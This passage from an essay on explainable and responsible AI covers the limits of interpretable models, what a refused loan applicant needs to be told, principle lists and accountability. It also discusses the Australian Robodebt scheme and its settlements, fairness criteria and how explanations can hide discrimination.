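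Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means that explanations are short. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, adopts the same meaning, though he doubts that anyone can define interpretability rigorously. A defender of trees may not accept that meaning, because a path with an unnecessary test still faithfully records how the tree reached its answer, and Rudin promised faithful explanations.

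The reply works for an auditor who wants to trace the computation. It works less well for the applicant, who will probably take everything in her letter as a reason for the refusal. To tell her which facts mattered, the lender has to run another program after the tree has produced a decision. The result is a further explanation, though it is exact, unlike the approximating second model that Rudin warns against. Izza and colleagues end up defending trees for a different reason, which is that exact explanations of them are quick to compute.

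### Size, rule lists and the cost of exactness

A path through a decision tree often includes more conditions than an explanation needs, but the rule that applies in a rule list can include too few. In a rule list, a program tries each rule in turn and stops at the first one that applies. Marques-Silva's 2023 paper includes a list of seven rules over inputs that are either true or false. The first rule gives the answer 1 if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true, and the fourth gives 0 if $x_4$ and $x_6$ are both true. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are false and the fourth rule applies. The fact that $x_4$ and $x_6$ are true doesn't fully explain the answer, because another case could have both true and still get a 1 from the first rule. A complete explanation also has to include that $x_3$ is false, which isn't part of the fourth rule.

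Exact explanations are also harder to compute for decision lists than for decision trees. According to Marques-Silva, finding one irreducible explanation is fast for a tree but intractable in the worst case for a list. Modern solvers handle lists well in practice, so this needn't stop a lender from using them. Even so, a model that is easy to read from top to bottom can be awkward to explain in a particular case.

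Even for trees, the difficulty of producing an explanation depends on which kind the lender wants. An irreducible explanation contains no unnecessary inputs, but a different explanation might be shorter. Izza and colleagues report that finding the shortest is NP-hard, which Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly for every large tree. There can also be many irreducible explanations. Izza and colleagues found 39 for one path with ten tests, each using two to four inputs. All 39 are true, so a lender that sends the applicant only one must choose among them, and the tree does not determine which would help her most.

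A transparent model can become too large to follow well before its mathematics becomes too difficult. Rudin recommends small models for data of this kind because people can handle only about five to nine things at once. Deep trees far exceed that limit. Izza and colleagues report a 40-step path for which five or six inputs were enough, so trimming made that explanation manageable. But Marques-Silva warns that in some domains even explanations that cannot be trimmed further are much larger than people can understand. One remedy is to accept a shorter explanation that guarantees the answer with high probability instead of certainty, but this gives up some of the exactness that made the transparent model attractive.

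Linear formulas can also grow too large. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, imagine one with 10,000 inputs. Each coefficient is easy to understand, since it is the amount the result changes when that input increases by one unit. It is also easy to see that the formula adds these contributions together, but with 10,000 of them, this explains almost nothing about why the model gives the results it does. Sorting the inputs into meaningful groups, such as income and past loans, might help, but if a program generated the inputs, there may be no meaningful groups to find.

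Given these results, the first statement in the argument is still true of the refused applicant's three-condition rule and of the points card. But it is doubtful for many of the models people call transparent, including trees built by programs designed to produce readable ones.

### Whether the reader can follow the model

The third statement in the argument is about people, so it needs evidence about people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a model. Some could see how the model combined its inputs, while others saw the same model as a black box. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimate for a new flat. But people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing its large errors, possibly because they had too much information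 to take in.

A loan officer who handles files every day might do better than people pricing flats in an experiment. Still, the result shows that the argument combines two separate abilities: predicting a model's output, which is close to what researchers mean by understanding the model, and noticing when that output is wrong. Noticing an error requires attention to the details of the case, such as a flat's unusual layout or the better-paid job an applicant starts next month. An officer who knows the points card by heart may look less closely at the applicant.

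Rudin fairly counters that if COMPAS were transparent, judges could see what it leaves out. It does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Transparency can therefore help people notice that a model ignores something, even if it makes them worse at spotting a bad result. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the missing factor matters in every case or only in the one at hand.

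Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, approach the same problem as model builders. They designed a neural network to detect students who exploit a tutoring program, for instance by guessing until an answer is accepted. During training, they pushed the network's weights towards 0 or 1 so that people can read each learned pattern as a short sequence of actions that are either present or absent. They wanted these patterns to capture everything the network has learned about the behaviour.

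Still, they adopt a definition under which parameters, however readable, are only evidence, and an explanation is what someone gets by interpreting that evidence. They add that a sound interpretation of complete evidence may still be too complex for its audience. On this view, it's slightly misleading to write that a transparent model provides its own explanation. The card shows a deduction of 2 points for each full 1,000 of debt, but a person has to work out that this is why the applicant fell short.

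Pinto and Paquette also describe two ways to check whether the audience has understood. In forward simulation, people see some inputs and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they find a change to the inputs that would alter the output. A lender could do both with its points card in an afternoon. For the first, it could give twenty customers an invented applicant with an income of 2,300, debts of 9,500 and one missed payment, and ask them for the result. The correct answer is 20 + 23 − 18 − 5 = 20 points, which is just enough. If half of them forget that only full thousands of debt count, the card is less clear than the bank's staff think.

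### What the rule does not tell the applicant

Suppose the refused applicant passes both tests and fully understands the lender's original rule about income, debts and missed payments. Whether she needs any further explanation depends on what explanations are for.

According to *What goes into an explanation?*, a page by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the primary aim is "justifying a particular result to the individual whose interests are affected by it", not making a model understood. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020) describe their joint guidance, which includes this page, as good practice, not as a statutory code. The page distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A transparent model's rule covers most of the first type, which gives the reasons for a decision,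 but little of the other five.

The rule shows that debts matter, but not what figure the clerk entered for her, where it came from or how old it was. If the lender bought her credit record from another company, she may also want to know whether anyone checked it. The ICO treats these details as a separate data explanation because people need them to challenge a decision based on incorrect or irrelevant information.

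The rule also doesn't show why the limit is 2,000. Perhaps borrowers below that income often failed to repay, or perhaps a manager simply chose a round number. Rudin states that she uses "explanation" to mean an account of how the model works, not how the world works, so she doesn't claim to answer this question.

To explain whether a decision was fair, The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* suggests showing whether a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same one. The applicant can see from the published rule that they would have, because it uses neither ethnicity nor gender. But the rule may still be unfair. If women in the area earn less than men, a minimum income will turn away more women, including some who would have repaid. To judge this, the applicant needs to know how many people in each group the lender refuses and how many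 of those it accepts repay their loans. The lender has some of these figures, but the rule doesn't include them.

She also doesn't know who is responsible for the decision. Under the ICO's guidance, a responsibility explanation should direct her to the team that reviews decisions and describe what the reviewer will consider and how long the review will take. This is the clearest case against treating explanation as a matter of understanding models, because she couldn't learn how to contact that team from the model's list of conditions, however short.

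It is less clear whether the rule shows her what to change. She can calculate that either an income of 2,000 or debts of 10,000 would have been enough. But she can't tell whether the lender will still use this rule in six months, or whether a new loan to pay off the old ones would count as debt. With a tree of 23 paths, she would probably need help even with the calculation.

The remaining types concern how well the rule works and how it affects people. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, the tree for lending data was right on 73% of the test cases, but someone could read the whole tree without learning its accuracy. The Alan Turing Institute recommends giving such figures with their uncertainty. It also suggests explaining to people how a system is likely to affect them before any decision, while they can still take those effects into account.

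The six types reflect a distinction between computation and justification. The Alan Turing Institute splits transparency into interpretability, which is knowing how and why a model behaved as it did, and justifiability, which is being able to show that the decision and the process behind it were sound. A transparent model shows the applicant how the decision was computed. It can also help with justification, since Rudin is surely right that people can detect and debate unfairness more easily in a model they can read, though a discriminatory rule can be just as easy to read as a fair one.

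A defender of the original argument could reply that telephone numbers and repayment figures are not explanations of the model. That is correct, and it makes the second statement true by definition. But the argument would then establish only that the *model* needs no further explanation, whereas the applicant asked about the *decision*, which also depended on a clerk, a credit record and a policy.

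### A test for inherent explainability

If some transparent models are too large to understand, it would help to have a way to identify them. Merry and colleagues complain that researchers mostly rely on intuition to judge whether a model is explainable, which a regulator cannot audit. They propose a criterion that a developer can show a model meets and that somebody else can check.

They define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for a particular audience and purpose. A model is explainable if an accurate representation exists, the audience can understand its language, and it serves the purpose. To show that such a representation exists, the developer draws the model as a network of operations, divides it into parts, and annotates each part with a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. For the points card, the claim might be that each full 1,000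 of debt takes away 2 points, and the evidence would be the corresponding line on the card.

Annotating each part of a model does not explain how the parts work together. For example, the risks from age and blood pressure might add up, multiply or interact in some other way. Merry and colleagues therefore also require annotations for combinations of parts, and for combinations of those, until one annotation covers the whole model. A model passes if every part and every combination has a valid annotation. This criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

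Merry and colleagues' main example is PREDICT, a formula that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over five years. It has 12 inputs and 3 interactions between them. The full explanation has 12 annotations for the inputs, 4 for groups such as demographics and treatments, and 1 for the whole formula. One claim is that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%, which means that over ten years, other things being equal, the rate of such events roughly doubles. The annotations were written for academics who work with predictive models. A patient would need the ten-year figure because the yearly one sounds modest, although both describe the same coefficient.

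The proposal's most useful idea is its distinction between a model that is explainable and one that somebody has explained. A model is explainable if a complete set of annotations could exist, and explained to the extent that someone has written and verified them. PREDICT was explainable before Merry and colleagues began, and the lender's rule was explainable even while it was locked in a drawer. The mistake in the original argument is to confuse the two, going from the fact that people *could* understand the model to the conclusion that nobody has to do anything further.

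The criterion is a weaker test than it first appears. Decision trees pass because the developer can annotate each path with its own conditions and add that exactly one path applies to each case. A path full of unnecessary tests would also pass, because its annotation would still be true. The 10,000-input formula formally passes too, and Merry and colleagues have to rely on their definition of an explanation to rule it out, because the account would explain nothing to most audiences. The result therefore depends on the audience, so two regulators with different audiences in mind could apply the test to the same model and disagree.

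Their argument against ordinary neural networks also proves less than they suggest. A small network with 336 connections has $2^{336}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{101}$, possible subsets of connections, which they consider intractable to search for meaningful parts. The lender's network, with 480 connections, would have about $3 \times 10^{144}$. But the 10,000-input formula has far more subsets than either, and nobody needs to search them to see how it works. The network is difficult to understand because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so its structure doesn't show where one part ends and another begins.

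The proposal still lets a regulator request the annotations and name the people who must be able to understand them, instead of accepting a lender's word that its model is inherently interpretable. Merry and colleagues admit that annotations take a lot of time to produce and that no tools exist to help, apart from generative AI, which they used to draft their own annotations before checking them by hand. A rule with three conditions, however, would take minutes to annotate.

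### The version of the claim that survives

A lender with a small, readable model doesn't need a second, approximate model to explain how the first one reached its answer. That part of the claim is true, and it is the part Rudin argued for. The lender can derive the reasons for any decision from the model itself, and for a decision tree this can be done exactly in a fraction of a second. A lender with a neural network can't count on that, because such exact explanations have been hard to compute for medium-sized and large networks. Marques-Silva does report considerable progress with explanations that guarantee the same answer only for cases close to the original.

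The applicant also needs information that the model does not contain. Her letter should give the two conditions she met and leave out her payment record, which made no difference. It should state the income of 1,800 and debts of 12,000 that the lender recorded, and where those figures came from. It should also include the name of the team that can correct them, the evidence for the limits of 2,000 and 10,000, and what the lender knows about how often its rule is wrong. Only the two conditions come from the model, so the lender has to supply the rest whether the model is a card or a network.

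## Responsible AI and why explainability is only one part of it

If the lender sends the refused applicant that letter with nothing left out, she will understand the refusal about as well as the lender does. But the refusal is still illegal if the law forbids lenders to use one of those conditions, although the letter makes that easier to prove.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that explainable AI "does not suffice on its own" for an organisation that wants to build and use AI responsibly, because the organisation must also deal with principles such as privacy and fairness. Explainability doesn't replace those principles, even if it is their foundation, as some writers believe.

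### Responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI

Researchers use the term "responsible AI" far more often than they define it. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that set out what the term covers. This count somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because many of the 254 papers had no particular reason to define the term. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned privacy together with ethics, explanation or trust, and did not include "responsible" as a search term.

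All five papers include fairness, accountability and transparency, and four include privacy, but only two list explainability by name. The longest list also includes dignity, solidarity and social good.

Göllner and colleagues combine these lists to define responsible AI as human-centred AI that earns users' trust by making ethical decisions, meaning ones that are fair, accountable, unbiased, well-intentioned and consistent with laws and social norms. It also makes automated decisions explainable "while always preserving users privacy through a secure implementation". The word "always" implies that explanations and privacy never conflict. A bigger problem is that the definition describes the AI instead of the people who run it, although a system such as a points card has no intentions and can't be held to account.

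In *Responsible AI*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) define responsible AI as a "socio-technical ecosystem" of techniques, developers and practitioners, in which the people are aware of AI's effects on society and accountable for them. They also want the AI itself to reason about human values and act on them, a research goal that a lender using a points card could not meet. They collected 17,799 articles published since 2015 on subjects such as fairness, safety and privacy in AI. Only 380 of these, about 2%, used the term "responsible AI", so most research on the parts of responsible AI goes on under other names.

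Göllner and colleagues found that authors often use "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" interchangeably with "responsible AI", but Zhang and colleagues distinguish them. In their account, ethical AI concerns what society expects of AI, while trustworthy AI concerns whether a system is safe, secure, fair and protective of privacy, and which institutions and technical mechanisms keep it that way. Responsible AI is the attempt to put the principles into practice.

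For the lender, ethics concerns whether it may count an applicant's age against her, and trustworthiness concerns whether its network predicts well enough for anyone to rely on it. Responsible practice includes appointing someone to check both and giving that person the power to withdraw the network if it fails either check. UNESCO describes trustworthiness as an outcome of putting its principles into operation, and Göllner and colleagues likewise treat trust as something that responsible AI should produce.

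In practice the label on a document tells a reader little, and the list of principles under it tells much more.

### What the lists of principles require

Three of the best-known lists come from bodies with different roles. UNESCO's Recommendation sets out ten principles, which its member states apply voluntarily. NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI for organisations that manage AI risks. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out seven requirements. The table matches items across the lists by what they would require of the lender.

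| What the lender must do | UNESCO | NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the system predicts correctly and keeps doing so in real use | Part of proportionality (sound scientific foundations) | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Prevent the system from endangering people, property or the environment | Safety and security | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
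| Keep attackers from corrupting the system or stealing from it | Safety and security | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Collect, use and share personal data properly | Right to privacy, and data protection | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Avoid discrimination and correct harmful bias | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
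| Tell people about the system and explain its decisions | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Transparency |
| Name who answers for the system, and let others audit it | Responsibility and accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Keep people in charge of important decisions | Human oversight and determination | No separate item | Human agency and oversight |
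| Use AI only where it suits a legitimate aim | Proportionality and do no harm | No separate item | No separate item |
| Consider effects on society and the environment | Sustainability | No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Help the public understand AI and take part in governing it | Awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | No separate item | No separate item |

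A body may still address a subject where the table shows a gap. NIST, for instance, discusses human intervention under safety and advises organisations to assess a system's risks and benefits before deciding to deploy it. But the separate items show what each body thought important enough to name, and explainability takes up at most one place in each list. NIST lists it with interpretability, UNESCO pairs it with transparency, and the EU group puts it under transparency, alongside traceability and telling people that they are dealing with AI.

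Reviews of larger collections of such documents have found explainability in most of them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite an early version of a survey by Fjeld and colleagues in which 28 of 32 documents included explainability, and 26 of those 28 also discussed fairness. The final version, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covered 36 documents and found transparency and explainability in 94% of them, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and fairness in all of them. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents. Transparency, interpreted broadly enough to include explanation, was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

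These counts measure how often a subject comes up, so a document with one vague sentence on explainability counts as much as one with a whole chapter. They do show that bodies that value explainability almost never ask for it alone. Companies' own lists are similar. Zhang and colleagues report that Microsoft's six principles are accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Explainability isn't among the six by name.

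### Who has to answer for a decision

Explainability and accountability, the sixth and seventh rows of the table, are different kinds of thing. Explainability concerns how a system relates to an audience, and a lender can test it on its customers. Accountability is a relationship between people, in which someone at the lender owes the applicant an answer whether or not the model is easy to explain.

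UNESCO's Recommendation asks states to ensure that they can always attribute legal and ethical responsibility for an AI system, at every stage of its life, "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". People may choose to rely on an AI system because it works well, but under paragraph 36 the system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. A lender therefore can't defend refusing a loan by saying that the refusal came from an AI system.

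Answering for a decision also takes more than giving reasons. UNESCO wants people to be able to take objections to a designated staff member who can review and correct a decision. NIST's practical approaches to safety include being able to shut down or modify a system that behaves unexpectedly. The EU group adds redress for people harmed by a system and protection for those who report problems. All of this depends on authority, because a clerk who knows the points card by heart may still have no power to reverse a refusal she knows is wrong.

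Explanations do help people use such authority well. NIST writes that accountability presupposes transparency, and that it is hard to find out whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. But it warns that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. An auditor who can read the lender's card still has to look for faults, and the lender still has to correct any the auditor finds.

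Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe what an organisation needs to put principles into practice. It should train its staff, use a questionnaire that makes them consider a system's effects, provide tools for answering the questions, and decide who is responsible for what. The tools include methods for explaining systems and measuring fairness. For assigning responsibility, they see a choice between committees that approve AI projects and a system that relies on employees' own sense of responsibility. They prefer the second for most purposes because it is faster, but would keep committees for a few important issues. Relying on employees works only if managers act on the concerns they raise, which managers did not do in Australia's best-known failure of automated government.

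### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. The scheme compared the income recipients had declared to the department with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients declared their income every fortnight, but the tax office held a total for a longer period, often a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme spread a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights and inferred that anyone who had declared less than the average in a given fortnight had under-reported.

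For example, suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits, with no earnings, from January to June. She declares all of this correctly. The scheme divides her annual earnings of 26,000 dollars by 26 and assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she was on benefits.

How much she seems to owe depends on how the benefit falls as income rises. If $b(y)$ is the benefit for someone with a fortnightly income of $y$, $Y$ is her pay for the year and $B$ is the set of benefit fortnights in which the average exceeds what she declared, the apparent debt is

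$$D=\sum_{t\in B}\Bigl[b(y_t)-b\bigl(\tfrac{Y}{26}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $y_t$ is the income she declared for fortnight $t$. Suppose that the benefit is 600 dollars and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 200. (These rates are illustrative.) She received 600 each fortnight, but with an income of 1,000 she would have been entitled to only 200. The difference is 400, and over 13 fortnights it comes to 5,200. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, she faces a demand for 5,720 dollars when she owes nothing.

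Averaging underestimates her income by 1,000 in each fortnight from July to December and overestimates it by 1,000 in each fortnight afterwards. These errors cancel out over the year, but she claimed benefits only in the second half, so only the overestimates affect her. Averaging gives the right result for people with steady pay, which is unusual among those who move in and out of benefits. Students were especially exposed, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

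The outcome could also depend on the dates an employer gave, because the scheme often averaged income over the reported period of employment. If her employer had written "July to December", the scheme would have assigned her 2,000 for each of those 13 fortnights and nothing for the rest, and there would have been no debt. If the employer had given the whole year, she would have had to prove the dates herself.

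Government staff had used averaging before, but LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* quotes an official finding that they did so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient". Compliance officers had examined each file, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments, with as little human involvement as possible. Recipients had to produce evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, and if they couldn't, the department treated the averaged figure as correct.

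### What the royal commission found

In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to obtain documents and question witnesses. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, which cannot be worked out from an annual average.

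Officials knew about this problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Their policy colleagues warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, the responsible ministers received a document noting that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

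A pilot provided a second warning. The commission calculated from its results that, at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff also raised concerns, and in January 2017 a whistle-blower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or their employers had already supplied. An officer in that position could have understood the calculation and seen that it was wrong, but been unable to correct it. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved.

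Outside bodies also failed to stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts in individual cases, but the department carried on. It paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. According to the royal commission, officials had concealed critical information from the Ombudsman. They had falsely claimed that the department had adjusted its plans after the 2014 legal advice.

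The failures also involved principles that have little to do with explaining a calculation. The commission saw a serious question over whether the tax office had lawfully shared people's income data for this purpose. It also learned that a number of people had died by suicide after the government alleged they owed debts. These deaths led to reviews of individual cases at most, and neither department systematically reviewed the debts.

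Establishing who was responsible took much longer than explaining the arithmetic. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The first, a general manager, had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. The second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because prosecutors could not use key admissions in a criminal trial.

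### Refunds and settlements

The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, and later cancelled the averaged debts and refunded what it had collected. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, gives the scale of the scheme. The first two amounts in the table overlap because the money recovered was part of the money demanded.

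| Item | Million Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people | at least 1,763 |
| Part of this recovered from about 381,000 people | about 751 |
| First settlement (2021) | about 112 |
| Second settlement (agreed in 2025): compensation | up to 475 |
| Second settlement: legal costs | up to 13.5 |
| Second settlement: administration | up to 60 |
| Both settlements together | up to about 660.5 |

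The royal commission's figures, 746 million refunded and 1.751 billion in debts written off, are each less than 1% lower than the court's. The gap is larger between the court's 433,000 people and the "more than 500,000 victims" that Australia's prime minister, Albanese, mentioned in 2023 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The higher number may include people who received a letter but never an averaged debt. The court's count is better for measuring unlawful debts because it has a clear definition.

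The first settlement covered legal costs and interest on the money the government had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The second came about because the royal commission had made thousands of documents public, and these supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires that a public officer knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The evidence came from emails and briefing papers, and an explanation of the averaging formula could not have supplied it. The claim never went to trial, so no court has ruled on it.

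Group members will not share all of the 548.5 million dollar settlement. From the 475 million in compensation, the court awarded 35 million to the company that funded the case, 170,000 to the eight people who led the claims and up to 130,000 for lawyers who tested the settlement on the members' behalf. That leaves about 439.7 million before interest. People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed 1,750 dollars without proving any loss, or apply for an individual assessment. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. A person who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for full compensation.

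### Whether Robodebt is a fair test

Robodebt involved no machine learning. Its central formula was ordinary division, and it arguably falls outside UNESCO's description of AI as technology that processes data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". Someone could therefore object that the case is irrelevant to AI.

Robodebt's simplicity makes it a useful test of whether explainability is enough. Officials' failure to stop the scheme can't be blamed on a calculation they didn't understand, as it might have been if the department had used a neural network. Anyone who can divide by 26 can simulate the calculation, and the department's lawyers and policy staff saw what was wrong with it before the scheme began. A more complex model would still have needed a legal basis, accurate results and staff who could correct mistakes. But Robodebt is not evidence of how much explanations would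 help when a model is too complex to follow, and they may matter more in those cases.

The second, stronger objection is that a scheme can be easy to explain without anyone explaining it to the people who receive the demands. Beach describes notices that pointed to a difference between two sets of income figures and asked the recipient to confirm or update them. A recipient could read that without learning that the department would spread her pay evenly across fortnights, including those in which she had earned nothing. The royal commission evidently thought communication was inadequate, because it recommended that government departments disclose their use of automated decisions, explain the process in plain language on their websites and open their rules to independent experts. So the objector can claim that Robodebt failed for lack of explanation.

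This is partly right. A letter that set out the division would have told the woman in the example which payslips to look for, and publishing the formula earlier might have brought earlier challenges. But in early 2017, as the royal commission put it, the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were "publicly laid bare". Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about averaging that year. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years, until November 2019, because no one in authority was willing to stop it.

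Even a perfect letter would not have made the demands lawful. Recipients would have learned exactly how the government had reached a figure it had no right to use, and they would still have had to find five-year-old payslips.

The royal commission's recommendations reflect this. Only two of the 56 numbered recommendations concern automated decisions specifically, and one of those is for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Thirteen concern government lawyers, and others concern how officials brief Cabinet and cooperate with the Ombudsman. The government accepted all 56 fully or in principle, according to Services Australia.

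### A readable model that discriminates

Robodebt's formula was the same for everyone, and it went wrong because it ignored when people had earned their money. A model that is easy to read can also put one group at a disadvantage, even if group membership isn't one of its inputs, because another input can serve as a proxy for it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give the example of postcodes in credit rating.

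Suppose the lender adds a line to its points card that deducts 6 points for an address in the city's eastern district. An applicant who lives elsewhere, with an income of 2,400, debts of 10,000 and no missed payments, scores 20 + 24 − 20 = 24 and gets the loan. His colleague with the same figures lives in the eastern district, scores 18 and is refused. Anyone can read the line, and the card doesn't mention ethnicity.

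Suppose that 1,000 people apply from the eastern district, 700 of them from an ethnic minority, and 4,000 apply from elsewhere, 400 of them from that minority. The deduction affects 700 of the 1,100 minority applicants (64%) and 300 of the 3,900 others (about 8%). These percentages reveal the problem, but the card doesn't include them, just as it doesn't show that the minimum income turns away more women.

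Explanation methods can help the lender notice. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest using SHAP with both protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, and ordinary inputs, to uncover correlations between them that developers had missed. The lender needs data on ethnicity for this, which it may not have. It also has to decide what would count as fair, and no explanation of the model can settle that. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe three criteria for comparing groups:

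- *Independence* requires the lender to accept the same share of each group.
- *Separation* requires it to accept the same share of those who would repay in each group, and the same share of those who would not.
- *Sufficiency* requires accepted applicants to be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

A lender usually can't satisfy all of these criteria, even though each sounds reasonable. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in group A and 50 in group B. In both groups, the lender's model accepts 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it satisfies separation. It accepts 72 + 4 = 76 people from group A and 45 + 10 = 55 from group B, which violates independence. Of those it accepts, 95% repay in group A and 82% in group B, which violates sufficiency. Even a model that predicted every repayment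 correctly would violate independence, because it would accept 80 people from group A and 50 from group B.

Someone therefore has to choose a criterion and defend the choice, perhaps to a court. The lender may then have to change how it weights its training data, build a fairness constraint into training or adjust the cut-offs for different groups. Explanations can inform these changes, but the lender still has to make them.

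### When an explanation hides the unfairness

An explanation can also make unfairness harder to see. The lender could write to the refused applicant in the eastern district that he would have got the loan with debts just under 10,000. This is true, because he would have lost 18 points for debt instead of 20 and reached the required total of 20. The letter gives him something useful to do but doesn't mention his address, so unless he compares his result with his colleague's, he will probably conclude that he was refused because of his debts.

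That lender may simply have chosen the most practical advice, but others could mislead on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed that a company can take a discriminatory black box and search for a simple surrogate that closely imitates its decisions while appearing fair. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) presented models that discriminated against real people while those two explanation methods pointed to harmless inputs. Both studies show that such deception is possible, but they don't measure how often companies attempt it. Still, a regulator should not accept a lender's explanation as proof that its model is fair. Comparing actual decisions across groups is a better check, since the lender can't change that result by choosing a different explanation.

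Deck and colleagues (2024) examined 175 articles in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and identified seven typical claims about how explanations improve fairness. They found that the claims were often vague, made without specifying what fairness required, or inconsistent with what the methods could do. They recommend treating explainable AI as one tool among many.

A more careful claim would state who will use the explanation, what kind of unfairness they are looking for and how the explanation would reveal it. The lender could reasonably claim that a regulator who reads the whole points card will find the deduction for the eastern district. To judge whether the deduction is discriminatory, the regulator would also need the 64% and 8% figures and the lender's reasons for adding it.

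## Can a system that nobody can fully explain be used responsibly?

A regulator can compare a lender's refusals across districts without understanding the lender's neural network. If the comparison shows no unfairness, and other tests show that the network predicts well, it isn't obvious what an explanation would add. Some researchers think a system can't be used responsibly without an explanation. Others reply that people, especially doctors, have long relied on things they couldn't explain. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where mistakes are serious and researchers can sometimes count them.

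### Explainability as a foundation

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, conclude that responsible AI could not exist without explainability. They reviewed principles from researchers, companies and governments, settled on six (fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety), and treat explainability as the foundation of them all. Most other writers who include explainability list it as one principle among several.

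Their main reason is that developers have to find a fault before they can correct it, and explanations help them find it. If SHAP shows that an applicant's gender contributed most to a home loan refusal, the developers know what to fix. Baker and Xiang also describe a study of models that predict whether young offenders will reoffend. LIME showed that the models relied mostly on facts the young people could not change, such as sex and nationality, whenever these were in the data. The models also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for men and foreigners than for others.

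For robustness, they cite a score based on counterfactual explanations. Suppose two networks both accept an applicant. The first would refuse him if his monthly income were 20 lower, and the second only if it were 400 lower. A small typing error could change the first network's answer but not the second's. Averaged over $n$ applicants, the score is in essence

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i,x_i^{*})$$

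where $x_i^{*}$ is the closest altered version of file $x_i$ for which the model $f$ changes its answer, and $d$ is the distance between the two. A higher score means a more robust model.

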